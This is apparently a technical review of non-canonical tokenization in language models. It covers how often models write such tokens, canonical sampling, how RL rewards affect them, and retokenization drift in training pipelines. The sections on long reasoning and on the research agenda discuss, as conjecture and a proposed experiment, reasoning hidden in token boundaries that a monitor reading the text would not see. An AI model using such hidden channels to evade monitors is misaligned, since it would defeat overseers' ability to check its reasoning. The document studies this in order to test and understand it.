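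Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the improvement from one copy to ten partly to seeing several tokenizations of each question. That cannot explain the improvement with the canonical sets, where the ten copies are identical and only give the model more practice. The fair comparison is between sets of the same size, where varying the tokenization raised the average score on random tokenizations by 0.2 points with ten copies and by 1.1 with 30. These differences are small and appear to come from one training run per set, so it would be good to replicate them with several.

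All the training questions were in English, but the average over all the test languages improved. Much of that improvement could come from better knowledge of the task, since canonical training had a similar effect. The extra 1.1 points are a sign that practice with split English words may also help slightly with split words in other languages.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

These results are compatible with the large benefit of supervised instruction tuning, which also uses canonical text, because the studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured whether a base model learned to write a sensible reply to a split prompt. Both fine-tuning studies measured whether a model chose the right answer and compared that with its canonical accuracy. A model can learn to reply in normal English while the gap between its two accuracy scores stays the same or grows.

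The studies also started from different models. Ghosh and Jyothi's model could already follow instructions, so it had little room to improve at this. Steger and colleagues did start from a base model, but they scored it by the probability it gave each answer option. It never had to write a reply, so their test could not detect the improvement that Zheng and colleagues saw.

The training data also differs. Instruction tuning covers many topics and kinds of request, so the model is unlikely to do well by memorizing facts about particular tokens. The Language Game has six kinds of question about 1,000 words, which makes such memorization much more useful. Science questions are somewhere in between, which may be one reason canonical training widened the gap so little there. Another possible reason is that Ghosh and Jyothi used a learning rate 40 times lower, which usually changes a model less.

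Training on varied tokenizations still looks like a precaution with few drawbacks when the fine-tuning data is narrow. It doesn't slow the model down in use, and in both studies moderate amounts reduced canonical accuracy little or not at all. But both studies tested their fine-tuned models only on multiple-choice questions. It is not yet known whether the same training makes longer answers more reliable, or whether it works for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

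## Non-canonical tokens in a model's own output and reasoning

Models sometimes write non-canonical tokens themselves and then read them back. A model that reasons at length may write many thousands of tokens before it answers, so even if non-canonical tokens are rare, they could appear in a large share of its outputs.

### Why a model trained on canonical text writes anything else

At each step, a model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

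p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

The softmax function assigns every token a probability above zero, so training on canonical text can lower the probability of non-canonical continuations but never remove it. These small probabilities also add up over a large vocabulary. If 100,000 non-canonical continuations each had a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability would be one in 10,000.

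In some contexts, a particular non-canonical token is likely. In one informal test, Llama-3.2-1B was prompted to write two given words with nothing between them. It produced *keyboard* eight times, always as the tokens *key* and *board*, although its vocabulary has a single token for the whole word. The two words appear separately in the prompt, so copying one after the other is the obvious way to follow it.

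Misspelled input seems to have a similar effect. *Canonical Autoregressive Generation* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2025) tested instruction-tuned models on rephrasing short Wikipedia texts and on correcting typos in them, with the typos made by replacing about 10% of the lowercase letters. In English, Llama-3.1-8B used non-canonical tokens in 0.2% of its rephrased texts and 5.5% of its corrected ones, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 0.7% and 8.6%. The tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into small pieces, and the model may copy some of them while it corrects the rest.

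### How often it happens

Dong and Qin audited four instruction-tuned models by re-encoding their outputs and comparing the result with the tokens the models had sampled. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 256 prompts in three settings, so every percentage in the table is a share of 2,048 outputs:

| Model | Three-digit addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
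| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Very few tokens changed, even in the worst setting. An affected output differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens differed in any setting. The outputs were short, limited to 24 tokens for addition and 200 for GSM8K.

The audit found 274 places where the model's tokens differed from the tokenizer's. In 201 of them, the tokenizer joined tokens that the model had written separately, such as *key* and *board*. In another 65, the number of tokens was the same but a boundary was in a different place. For example, a model wrote *H* and *AVING* where the tokenizer produces *HAV* and *ING*. In the other eight, the model used fewer tokens than the tokenizer would.

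Rates are much higher in some other languages. The next table gives the share of outputs with non-canonical tokens in two of the tasks that Chatzi and colleagues used:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing | Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| French | 2.2% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| German | 5.7% | 4.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% |
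| Swahili | 10.3% | 18.0% | 32.7% | 42.5% |
| Turkish | 17.0% | 17.0% | not tested | not tested |

The highest rate in any task was 44.4%, for Qwen2.5-7B in the Turkish translation tests. Common English words often have their own token, while long Turkish and German words usually need several, so the model has more chances to produce a non-canonical split. The model was probably also trained on less text in these languages.

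The pattern does not extend to languages that the tokenizer splits almost into single characters, which is why Chatzi and colleagues tested only languages in the Latin script. Many of Ghosh and Jyothi's Armenian sentences have only one possible tokenization with Qwen3's vocabulary.

The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.1-8B on English school mathematics. Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical tokens in 4.2% of outputs, but Dong and Qin found them in at most 0.24%. Different sampling settings may explain much of the gap. Dong and Qin used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. This excludes most non-canonical tokens. Chatzi and colleagues report a temperature of 1 and mention no such cut-off. Their outputs may also have been longer. A rate of non-canonical output is therefore hard to interpret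 without the sampling settings.

Commercial models are harder to audit because some services return only text and a token count. If the count differs from the length of the canonical tokenization, the output must have been non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues used this test on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it gives only a lower bound on non-canonical outputs, since it misses those where token boundaries move without changing the count. Such shifts made up about a quarter of the differences in Dong and Qin's audit.

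### Whether larger models do it less

Dong and Qin's audit suggests that larger models write non-canonical tokens less often. Across the three settings, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 12 outputs with non-canonical tokens out of 6,144, and Qwen3-8B wrote one. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 193, but it belongs to an older generation, so size may not be the only reason for its higher count.

Informal measurements by other researchers appear to conflict. In one set, the share of non-canonical tokens falls clearly with model size within model families. In another, the share of outputs containing any non-canonical tokens does not fall with size, even for a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters. These results could both be right, because if a larger model produces non-canonical tokens half as often but writes outputs three times as long, a larger share of its outputs will contain at least one.

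Results from Vieira and colleagues allow another comparison. They estimated Z, the probability that a base model writing without a prompt produces an entirely canonical text. If we keep only the canonical texts, each becomes 1/Z times as likely, and the model's average loss on real text falls by log₂(1/Z) bits. For Llama-3.1-8B the loss fell by 1.4 bits, so Z is 2^(−1.4), or about 38%. The same calculation, which does not appear in the paper, gives these rough values for all six models:

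| Base model | Probability of an entirely canonical text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 26% |
| GPT-2 large | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% |

Neither family improves steadily with size. These probabilities are far lower than those for tuned models answering questions, probably because a base model without a prompt can write any kind of text in any language, and because the estimate includes even the least likely tokens. The GPT-2 figures depend on a limit of 1,024 tokens, and a higher limit would lower them.

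Larger models therefore probably write fewer non-canonical tokens in at least some families and tasks, but the evidence does not support a general rule. A useful test would measure what share of output tokens are non-canonical in several sizes of one model family, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

### Long chains of reasoning

Suppose each token has a probability r of being non-canonical, independently of the others. The probability that an output of n tokens contains at least one is

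1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is one in 10,000, this probability would be 5% for a short answer of 512 tokens, 63% for an output of 10,000 tokens, and over 99.9% for long reasoning of 100,000 tokens.

In practice, r varies widely. On GSM8K, one of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 outputs was affected, and each output had at most 200 tokens. If all of them had 200 tokens, the rate would be one event per 819,200 tokens, and a 10,000-token output would have a 1.2% chance of containing one. The outputs were probably shorter on average, which would make the chance somewhat higher, but one event is too few for a reliable estimate. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with the chat template, the rate implies a chance of at least 93% for an output of the same length.

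The events are not fully independent either. Dong and Qin's 274 differences occurred in 219 outputs, or 1.25 per affected output. If events at these low rates were independent, the figure would be about 1.03. A difficult name or a passage in another language can cause several non-canonical choices in one output, which would explain the clustering. Clustering means that fewer outputs are affected, but those outputs contain more non-canonical tokens on average.

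Chatzi and colleagues proved that with BPE and two other common kinds of tokenizer, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens come after it. A chain of 10,000 tokens is therefore non-canonical if a single word is split in a non-canonical way, even if every other token is the usual one. The theorem does not mean that one unusual token makes later ones more likely.

Training may do little to discourage non-canonical tokens in reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, the sequence a model produces before its final answer, from reasoning text, the English that people read in them. When training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning tokens can take any form that helps to produce it, and a non-canonical token does not lower the reward if the answer is still correct.

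### What reading these tokens back could do

The best evidence that tokenization can change a model's solution comes from experiments on prompts. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct many random tokenizations of the same problem. For each one, the model always chose its most likely next token, so any difference between its answers had to come from the tokenization. Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the probability that at least one of k tokenizations leads to a correct solution. If a random tokenization of a problem fails with probability f, then for that problem

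pass@retok(k) = 1 − fᵏ.

If a model fails a problem 90% of the time, its pass@retok on that problem would be 10% with one tokenization and 65% with ten. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

On the HumanEval programming problems, retokenization solved fewer problems than typos did. Temperature sampling, which keeps the prompt canonical and chooses output tokens at random according to their probabilities, solved more than either at every number of attempts. Retokenization also left the most problems with almost no chance of being solved. Because retokenized prompts are longer, it did even worse relative to the compute it used.

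Different tokenizations did not just produce the same program with small changes. To compare two programs, the researchers parsed each into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and collected all the subtrees of a fixed height. They ignored the choice of variable names and specific values. If S₁ and S₂ are the two collections, the distance is

d = 1 − 2|S₁ ∩ S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|).

Two programs with ten subtrees each, six of them shared, have a distance of 0.4. On most problems, the programs from retokenized prompts differed from each other more than the programs from temperature sampling did. Correct programs were about equally varied under both methods. Programs from different methods were also about as far apart as programs from the same method. Retokenization therefore changes which solution the model writes, but it doesn't seem to produce a different kind of solution.

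These results are hard to apply to reasoning because the experiments changed tokens throughout the prompt, while a model's own output may contain one split word in thousands of tokens. Reasoning models also usually sample their tokens at random, so their reasoning already varies from run to run. A non-canonical token would be a new problem only if it made the reasoning worse on average or changed the model's behaviour in a consistent way.

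One split word in a model's own output probably has only a small effect. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models still write canonical tokens when the whole prompt is retokenized, so they will probably do the same after one split word. Models also join the pieces of most split words within a few layers, which should limit the effect on later tokens.

A more worrying conjecture is that non-canonical tokens could gradually move a model into unusual internal states during a chain of thought while the text still looks normal, so a person or program reading it would see no sign of the change. No published experiment seems to show this happening. The conjecture builds on two findings: models write some non-canonical tokens, and retokenized prompts alter their hidden states and answers. It also assumes that the effect of a few such tokens persists or grows over a long chain, which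 nobody has measured.

The experiment would be fairly simple with an open model. Researchers could collect long chains in which the model itself wrote a non-canonical token, stop each chain some distance after that token, and make a copy with the canonical tokenization. They could then generate many continuations from both versions and compare the answers and the hidden states at matching points in the text. If the differences shrank as the chain continued, the conjecture would be wrong for that model.

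### What stored text leaves out

Many systems store a model's output as text, which does not record the boundaries between tokens. Re-encoding the text gives the canonical tokenization, even if the model generated different tokens. This usually doesn't matter to someone reading the output, but it can mislead anyone studying how the model produced it.

A model computes at each token position. If it wrote *key* and then *board*, it generated the second token after processing the first. Re-encoding the text merges them into the single token *keyboard*. A researcher who feeds the re-encoded text back into the model and examines the hidden state for *keyboard* is studying a computation that did not take place in the original run. Re-encoding can also hide steps, because a three-digit number that the model wrote one digit at a time may become a single token.

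Dong and Qin's audit also found less common problems. Three of Llama's outputs spelled out the name of a special token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned these into the special token. Three outputs reached the length limit in the middle of a multi-byte character, so the text no longer contained the original bytes. Rebuilding a conversation from stored messages can change the text as well as the tokens. Reapplying the chat template left the text unchanged in only two of the six cases Dong and Qin constructed.

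The solution is to save the token numbers with the text and use them in any later analysis. The record should also identify the exact tokenizer, since the numbers can't be interpreted without it. Transcripts that contain only text are still useful for most purposes, but analyzing individual token positions in them requires assuming that the original output was canonical. Based on the measured rates, this assumption seems reasonable for short English answers from some models, but poor for Turkish or for very long outputs.

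Token boundaries also affect what users pay, because many services charge per token. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two outputs with the same text can have different prices, and that a provider could report a longer tokenization than the model used. A user who receives only the text cannot check which tokenization the model used.

### Generating only canonical tokens

Another option is to stop the model from writing non-canonical tokens at all. Chatzi and colleagues proved that once an output is non-canonical, adding more tokens cannot make it canonical. It is therefore enough to check each new token and reject any that would make the output non-canonical.

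A method called canonical sampling gives a probability of zero to every token that would make the output non-canonical, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the algorithm adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability, then tries the tokens in descending order until one keeps the output canonical. This is equivalent to sampling from the scaled probabilities. If canonical continuations have 99.9% of the probability, the algorithm needs about 1.001 checks per token on average.

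The method can change the text, because it cannot go back and choose an earlier token again. In an invented example, a model starts a word with the single token *keyboard* 90% of the time and with *key* 10% of the time. After *key*, it writes *board* 80% of the time and the separate word *ring* 20% of the time. Canonical sampling forbids *board* there, so the model has to write *ring*:

| Text | Ordinary sampling | Canonical sampling | Keeping only canonical outputs |
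|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 98% | 90% | 97.8% |
| key ring | 2% | 10% | 2.2% |

The last column shows the result of letting the model finish and discarding every non-canonical output. This keeps the relative probabilities of the canonical outputs, but it can take much more compute. If 63% of long chains contain a non-canonical token, a system would have to generate an average of 2.7 complete chains to keep one.

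Chatzi and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, canonical sampling brings the distribution of token sequences closer to that of the training data. Their proof does not cover the distribution of the text itself. If *keyboard* should appear 98% of the time in the example, canonical sampling lowers the KL divergence from the correct distribution over token sequences from 0.083 to 0.051 nats, but raises the divergence from the correct distribution over text from zero to 0.051 nats.

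The effects on speed and task performance were small. Most tests took about the same time per token, and the largest increase was from 0.019 to 0.023 seconds. Accuracy on mathematics problems changed by no more than one percentage point in any language. Translation scores were the same or up to 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest loss was in correcting Portuguese typos, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

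Vieira and colleagues compared how well the step-by-step method and keeping only canonical outputs predicted real text. Keeping only canonical outputs did better for all six models on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. On Wikipedia text, the step-by-step method did better for five of the six, so the distortion in the example is not always harmful in practice.

They also fine-tuned two GPT-2 models with and without the restriction to canonical tokens. Before fine-tuning, the restriction improved the smaller model's predictions on Wikipedia text by 2.2 bits per passage. Afterwards, the restricted and unrestricted versions did equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning on canonical text apparently taught the model to give much less probability to non-canonical tokens, at least on text similar to its training data.

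## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning change

SFT brings most of the improvement in how fluently models reply to split prompts, and the later stages add less. It is less clear whether preference tuning and reinforcement learning make a model more invariant to tokenization. Jain and colleagues tested one model's accuracy after every stage, but their scores do not separate invariance from general ability. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the non-canonical tokens a model writes before and after reinforcement learning, so the best guide is a calculation of how the reward should affect these tokens.

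### OLMo-2 on programming problems

Jain and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on the 164 HumanEval problems after each of pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. For each problem, they used the canonically tokenized prompt and 150 random tokenizations of it, 30 at each of five rates of splitting. As in their tests of the finished model, they always took the most likely next token for these prompts and compared the results with temperature sampling from the canonical prompt.

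Scores on both kinds of prompt rose gradually during pretraining, jumped at SFT, rose further with DPO and hardly changed with RLVR. The model failed more often on retokenized prompts throughout. The paper draws two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile: that invariance emerges mainly through post-training, and that robustness follows overall competence and is not a separate skill.

The second conclusion fits better, partly because the same pattern appears in a test unrelated to tokenization. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how often the same four versions of OLMo-2 7B failed to recall information from their context. Out of 400 attempts, the base model failed 194 times, the SFT version 58, the DPO version 49 and the RLVR version 48. According to the paper, such comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of any one training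 objective.

### Why rising scores do not show growing invariance

Suppose a base model solves 20% of problems with canonical prompts and 10% with retokenized ones, and training then raises both scores. These invented outcomes are all compatible with that description:

| | Canonical | Retokenized | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| After, less invariant | 60% | 24% | 40% |
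| After, no change | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| After, more invariant | 60% | 45% | 75% |

Retention at each stage would distinguish them, but the published curves are a poor basis for calculating it because the canonical programs were sampled randomly and the retokenized ones were not. If later training makes a model's choices less random, its canonical score can rise even if its most likely program stays the same. The gap between the curves would then grow without any change in invariance.

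A higher pass@retok score at a hundred attempts could mean that the model has become *less* invariant to tokenization. A perfectly invariant model would write the same program for every tokenization, so its score would be no higher with a hundred attempts than with one. A score that rises with more attempts is therefore a sign of sensitivity.

A better test would use greedy decoding and one attempt per prompt in both conditions. It would also compare training stages only on problems that both versions of the model solve with canonical tokenization. Otherwise, a model that learns to solve some harder, more fragile problems could appear to lose invariance. Repeating the test with typos would show whether any improvement is specific to tokenization. The test would also need more than HumanEval's 164 problems, because a score near 50% on that many has a standard error of about four points, and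 the change from DPO to RLVR could easily be smaller.

### What each method rewards

DPO normally does not compare two tokenizations of the same response. For a better response *w* and a worse one *l*, both normally in their canonical tokenization, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p₀ is the model before DPO, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one loses more. The lost probability then goes to other outputs, which could include non-canonical ones. DPO could therefore change writer invariance in either direction.

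RLVR can directly reward non-canonical tokens because the model trains on its own samples. This training also gives the model some practice reading such tokens, but they are so rare in its samples that any direct effect on reader invariance is probably small.

### When both tokenizations are correct

The effect on writing is easier to see if we treat each complete output as a single choice. Give output *i* a score zᵢ, and let the softmax function turn the scores into probabilities pᵢ. If rᵢ is the reward for the output and r̄ is the average reward, the policy gradient changes each score in proportion to

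Δzᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

This is because raising zᵢ by a small ε adds εpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the probability of output *i* and takes εpᵢpⱼ from that of every other output *j*. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the rule for a single sampled output, and averaging it over all possible samples gives the same formula. An output with an above-average reward gains more if it is already likely.

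The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. The model can write a correct answer in its canonical tokenization, the same text in a non-canonical one, or a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.65:

| Output | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, canonical | 0.60 | 1 | +0.21 | 0.692 |
| Same text, non-canonical | 0.05 | 1 | +0.0175 | 0.048 |
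| Wrong | 0.35 | 0 | −0.2275 | 0.261 |

The non-canonical version receives the full reward and its score rises, but its probability falls slightly because the canonical version's score rises much more. If training continues in very small steps until the wrong answer's probability is down to 1%, the non-canonical version's probability falls to about 1.2% and the canonical version's reaches about 98%.

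Writer invariance therefore falls in this example even though the reward treats both tokenizations equally. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem: once a model gives only correct answers, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same reward, so the division depends on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward. In the example, however, both tokenizations meet that goal equally well, and the training steps towards it favour the more common one.

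Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, using the KL divergence. This can reverse the result. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the best possible model under such a penalty has

p(i) ∝ p₀(i) exp(rᵢ/β),

where p₀ is now the model before reinforcement learning and β is the strength of the penalty. Two tokenizations with the same reward keep their original ratio, here 12 to 1. With β = 0.5, the canonical version would end at 86.0%, the non-canonical one at 7.2% and the wrong answer at 6.8%. The non-canonical version would become more common, simply because it takes a share of what the wrong answer loses. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, however.

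Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited number of samples. When the model samples an output with probability p, the output's score moves by (1 − p) times the difference between its reward and the average. In the example, one sample of the non-canonical version raises its score by 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the canonical version. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that unlikely tokens have a disproportionate influence on updates for a similar reason. If a rare split happens to occur in a few successful rollouts, its score could rise substantially, even if the average effect favours canonical tokens.

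### When the non-canonical version works better

Real models choose one token at a time, and how they split one word can affect what they write next. Where two tokenizations diverge, the same formula applies to the choice of token, with the success rate after each token in place of the reward.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model chooses a non-canonical token 10% of the time, and that it succeeds 90% of the time after that token but only 60% of the time after the canonical one. The average success rate is 63%, so the non-canonical token's score changes by 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.63) = +0.027 and the canonical token's by −0.027. One step raises the probability of the non-canonical token from 10% to about 10.5%, and enough training would make it the model's usual choice.

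Two tokenizations of the same text can differ in success only if reader invariance is imperfect, meaning that how the model splits the text it generates affects how it processes that text afterwards. Arithmetic is a natural place to look for such a difference, since regrouping the digits in a prompt nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on long sums.

The main obstacle is that the model must sample the useful, non-canonical token before training can reinforce it. With two options, each step changes the gap between their scores by 2p(1 − p) times the difference in success rates, where p is the probability of the non-canonical token. If p were one in 10,000 instead of 10%, learning would start about 900 times more slowly, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes the token would fall from 57% to 0.08%. If the sampler leaves out the least likely tokens, the non-canonical token might never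 appear.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that long training can raise the probability of high-reward tokens that were initially unlikely, once the more likely tokens have stabilized. The model must still sample the unlikely tokens occasionally for this to happen.

Both examples assume that the trainer uses the tokens the model sampled. They also leave out that the model uses the same weights in every context, so rewarding a split in one context may change how the model writes in others.

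### What is known about lost variety

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied, but other training stages can reduce variety more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training. Diversity fell most at SFT when the examples came from just two teacher models, and most at DPO when they came from a broader range of sources. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty restored a modest part of the diversity lost at DPO. On some tasks, nearly all the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, while on others the correct answers became more alike.

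A strong KL penalty can preserve variety, but sometimes with a large loss in performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared this penalty with rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the PantryPlan task, the model trained with the strongest penalty kept more diversity and solved a slightly larger share of problems within eight attempts than the model trained with rehearsal. On MathIR, that share was 21% with the penalty and 82% with rehearsal.

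These studies measure how much a model's solutions vary, not how much their tokenization varies, so they are only indirect evidence about writer invariance. A model could write a hundred different solutions, all with canonical tokenization, or write the same solution with a hundred different tokenizations.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the token-by-token predictions of a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The predicted probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version's outputs and 98% in the other's. SFT changed many more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed the probabilities substantially, the new most likely token was usually already among the base model's top three. In the version trained without a KL penalty, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below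 1% in the base model, and in the other version almost none did.

Ordinary RLVR therefore seems unlikely to turn a very rare split into a model's preferred way of writing a word very often. It could more easily promote a split that the base model already used fairly often. The study does not show whether rare splits become even rarer, because its measure of change would barely register a token's probability falling from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

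### Two expectations and how to test them

*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda, proposes that reinforcement learning suppresses a model's ability to use its invariance to tokenization. It argues that common algorithms settle on a narrow set of outputs, which could stop a model from exploring other tokenizations. In a footnote, however, it says that reinforcement learning does not fundamentally change the phenomena, apart from the variety of outputs. Both claims could be true if reinforcement learning narrows what a model writes without changing how it processes input. The agenda has no measurements from before and after reinforcement learning to support either claim.

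Training can affect a model's answers more than the information inside it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while a separate program that read the information from its hidden states showed no trend. The same might happen with tokenization, but this experiment did not test it.

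A commenter on the agenda raises the opposite possibility, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to compute with non-canonical tokens. The commenter built a model that is too small to add three-digit numbers in one step but can add them by writing one digit at a time, which re-encoding would hide. This shows that such a computation is possible, but the commenter trained the model on it directly, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would discover it. The commenter plans to test this with a monitor that penalizes something in the canonical version of the text. Others in the discussion think it might work in a narrow area such as arithmetic but doubt that it would spread further.

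Neither expectation seems to have a published test. The Olmo 3 models that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning would suit a test of the first, because they skip SFT and DPO. Researchers could give several checkpoints the same contexts and add up the probability of all the next tokens that would make the text non-canonical. They would need to compare this total with the probability of other tokens that started out equally unlikely. If both groups lost the same share of their probability, the model would have become less random without shifting towards canonical tokens in particular.

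To test the second, researchers could first fine-tune a model to write sums with the digits grouped into tokens in two ways, each about half the time. They could then measure how often each grouping leads to the right answer, and train the model with RLVR. If the reward can promote useful non-canonical tokens, the more successful grouping should become more common, even when it is non-canonical. If the two were equally successful, whichever was slightly more common at the start should tend to become dominant. Repeating the experiment with the better grouping starting at 10%, 1% and 0.1% of outputs would show how rare a useful tokenization can be before reinforcement learning no longer promotes it.

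## Reinforcement learning on re-encoded text

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's non-canonical tokens only if the training software keeps them. Software that saves the model's output as text and tokenizes it again trains the model on canonical tokens, even where the model generated non-canonical ones.

### How training reaches tokens the model never chose

Reinforcement learning normally uses two programs. An inference engine runs the model to generate rollouts, and a trainer computes the updates. If the two exchange only text, this can happen:

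1. The model samples the tokens *H* and *AVING*.
2. The inference engine decodes them and saves the text "HAVING".
3. A checker reads the finished text and assigns a reward.
4. The trainer tokenizes the text and gets *HAV* and *ING*.
5. The trainer adjusts the probabilities of *HAV* and *ING*, neither of which the model chose.

The example comes from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, an article from October 2025 that gave the problem its name.

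The mistake is easiest to see in the formula for the update. For each rollout *t*, let A be its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The policy gradient is

the average of A · ∇ log p(t), over rollouts t sampled from the model.

This points towards higher reward because each sequence appears as often as the model's own probabilities imply. Re-encoding replaces it with

the average of A · ∇ log p(τ(κ(t))), over the same rollouts.

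The trainer is now adjusting some sequences that the model did not sample, so the update may no longer point towards higher reward.

Avoiding re-encoding is simple when the model writes a single answer, because the inference engine can pass the model's tokens directly to the trainer. It is harder with agents, which take many turns and use tools such as a search engine or a command line. A separate program, often called a harness, has to read the model's output as text to determine which tool to run. Most harnesses also communicate with the model through an interface that traditionally carried only text. The tokenizer can therefore re-encode the model's earlier output at every turn, which changes the context of everything that follows.

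A standard correction from Yao, Liu and colleagues applies when the inference engine and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. It reweights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. This does not work when re-encoding changes the tokens. If the engine has a probability for *H* and the trainer has one for *HAV*, there is no matching pair to compare.

### Changes that alter the text

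Discussions of retokenization drift often include changes to the text itself:

| Cause | Example | Same text? |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer chooses other boundaries | *H*, *AVING* becomes *HAV*, *ING* | yes |
| The software rewrites a tool call | {"name":"bash"} gains a space after the colon | no |
| The chat template removes old reasoning | the model's earlier thoughts disappear from its context | no |
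| The two programs use different templates | the same conversation has different markers | no |

Some of these changes are substantial. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) reports that the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove all reasoning before the last user message. Some harnesses label terminal output as a user message, so each command the model runs can cause the template to remove more of its earlier reasoning. Tool calls can also change. According to the vLLM article, some software automatically repairs invalid tool calls, which hides the model's mistakes from the trainer.

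Dong and Qin checked whether templates and tool calls also change the tokens without changing the text. This happened in none of the cases they constructed. All nine of their rewritten tool calls differed from the originals in text. They also tested 1,301 mathematics solutions containing calculator results, encoding each solution both segment by segment and as a whole. The tokens differed at only 19 of 8,564 segment boundaries, each time because an equals sign merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it.

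Unlike a change in tokenization, a change in text can remove information that the model used. Evidence that drift harms an agent is therefore weak evidence about non-canonical tokenization unless the study separates the two kinds of change.

### Passing the tokens through

The remedy is to pass token numbers between the programs, an approach called token-in, token-out. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, can now return the exact tokens of the prompt and response alongside the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) sums up the method in one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The training software keeps a running list of tokens and adds whatever the model samples. It decodes a copy to look for a tool call, then discards it.

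Only the tool's response still needs tokenizing. The software formats a dummy conversation with and without the response, then takes the extra tokens at the end of the longer version and adds them to the list. This works if adding a response leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families that Hugging Face checked. The exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line fix. The list also records which tokens the model wrote, so the trainer can leave the tool's tokens out of the loss.

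Keeping the tokens also saves computation. If each turn's tokens exactly continue the previous turn's, the trainer can process the whole task as one sequence instead of processing each turn separately. LMSYS estimates that this takes about a tenth of the computation for a typical software task with 30 to 50 turns.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that restoring the model's original tokens can introduce a new mistake. Suppose a model writes *H* and *AVING*, but the harness re-encodes the conversation before the next turn, so the model then reads *HAV* and *ING*. If the trainer puts *H* and *AVING* back into the context of that next turn, it evaluates the model's later tokens in a context the model never saw. The trainer therefore needs a record of the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote.

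Their own framework joins two turns only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new training sample. In their coding experiments, each rollout produced 2.4 samples on average. Splitting rollouts this way can distort the reward calculation. If a successful rollout becomes three samples and a failed one stays whole, the average reward is 3/4 per sample but 1/2 per rollout. A token mismatch would then change how strongly the trainer reinforces the successful rollout. They recommend averaging over rollouts for both the advantage and the loss. The best validation score was 38.2% with both changes and 35.0% with neither, but changing only the advantage lowered it to 33.1%. Splits also have other causes, such as templates that remove part of the conversation.

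Several large training systems now pass the sampled tokens to the trainer instead of re-encoding the text. The *GLM-5* (2026) report calls this critical when generation and training run at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the inference server control of tokenization and overrides any tokens the agent supplies. *Polar* (2026) copies the sampled tokens from the inference engine and trains only on those.

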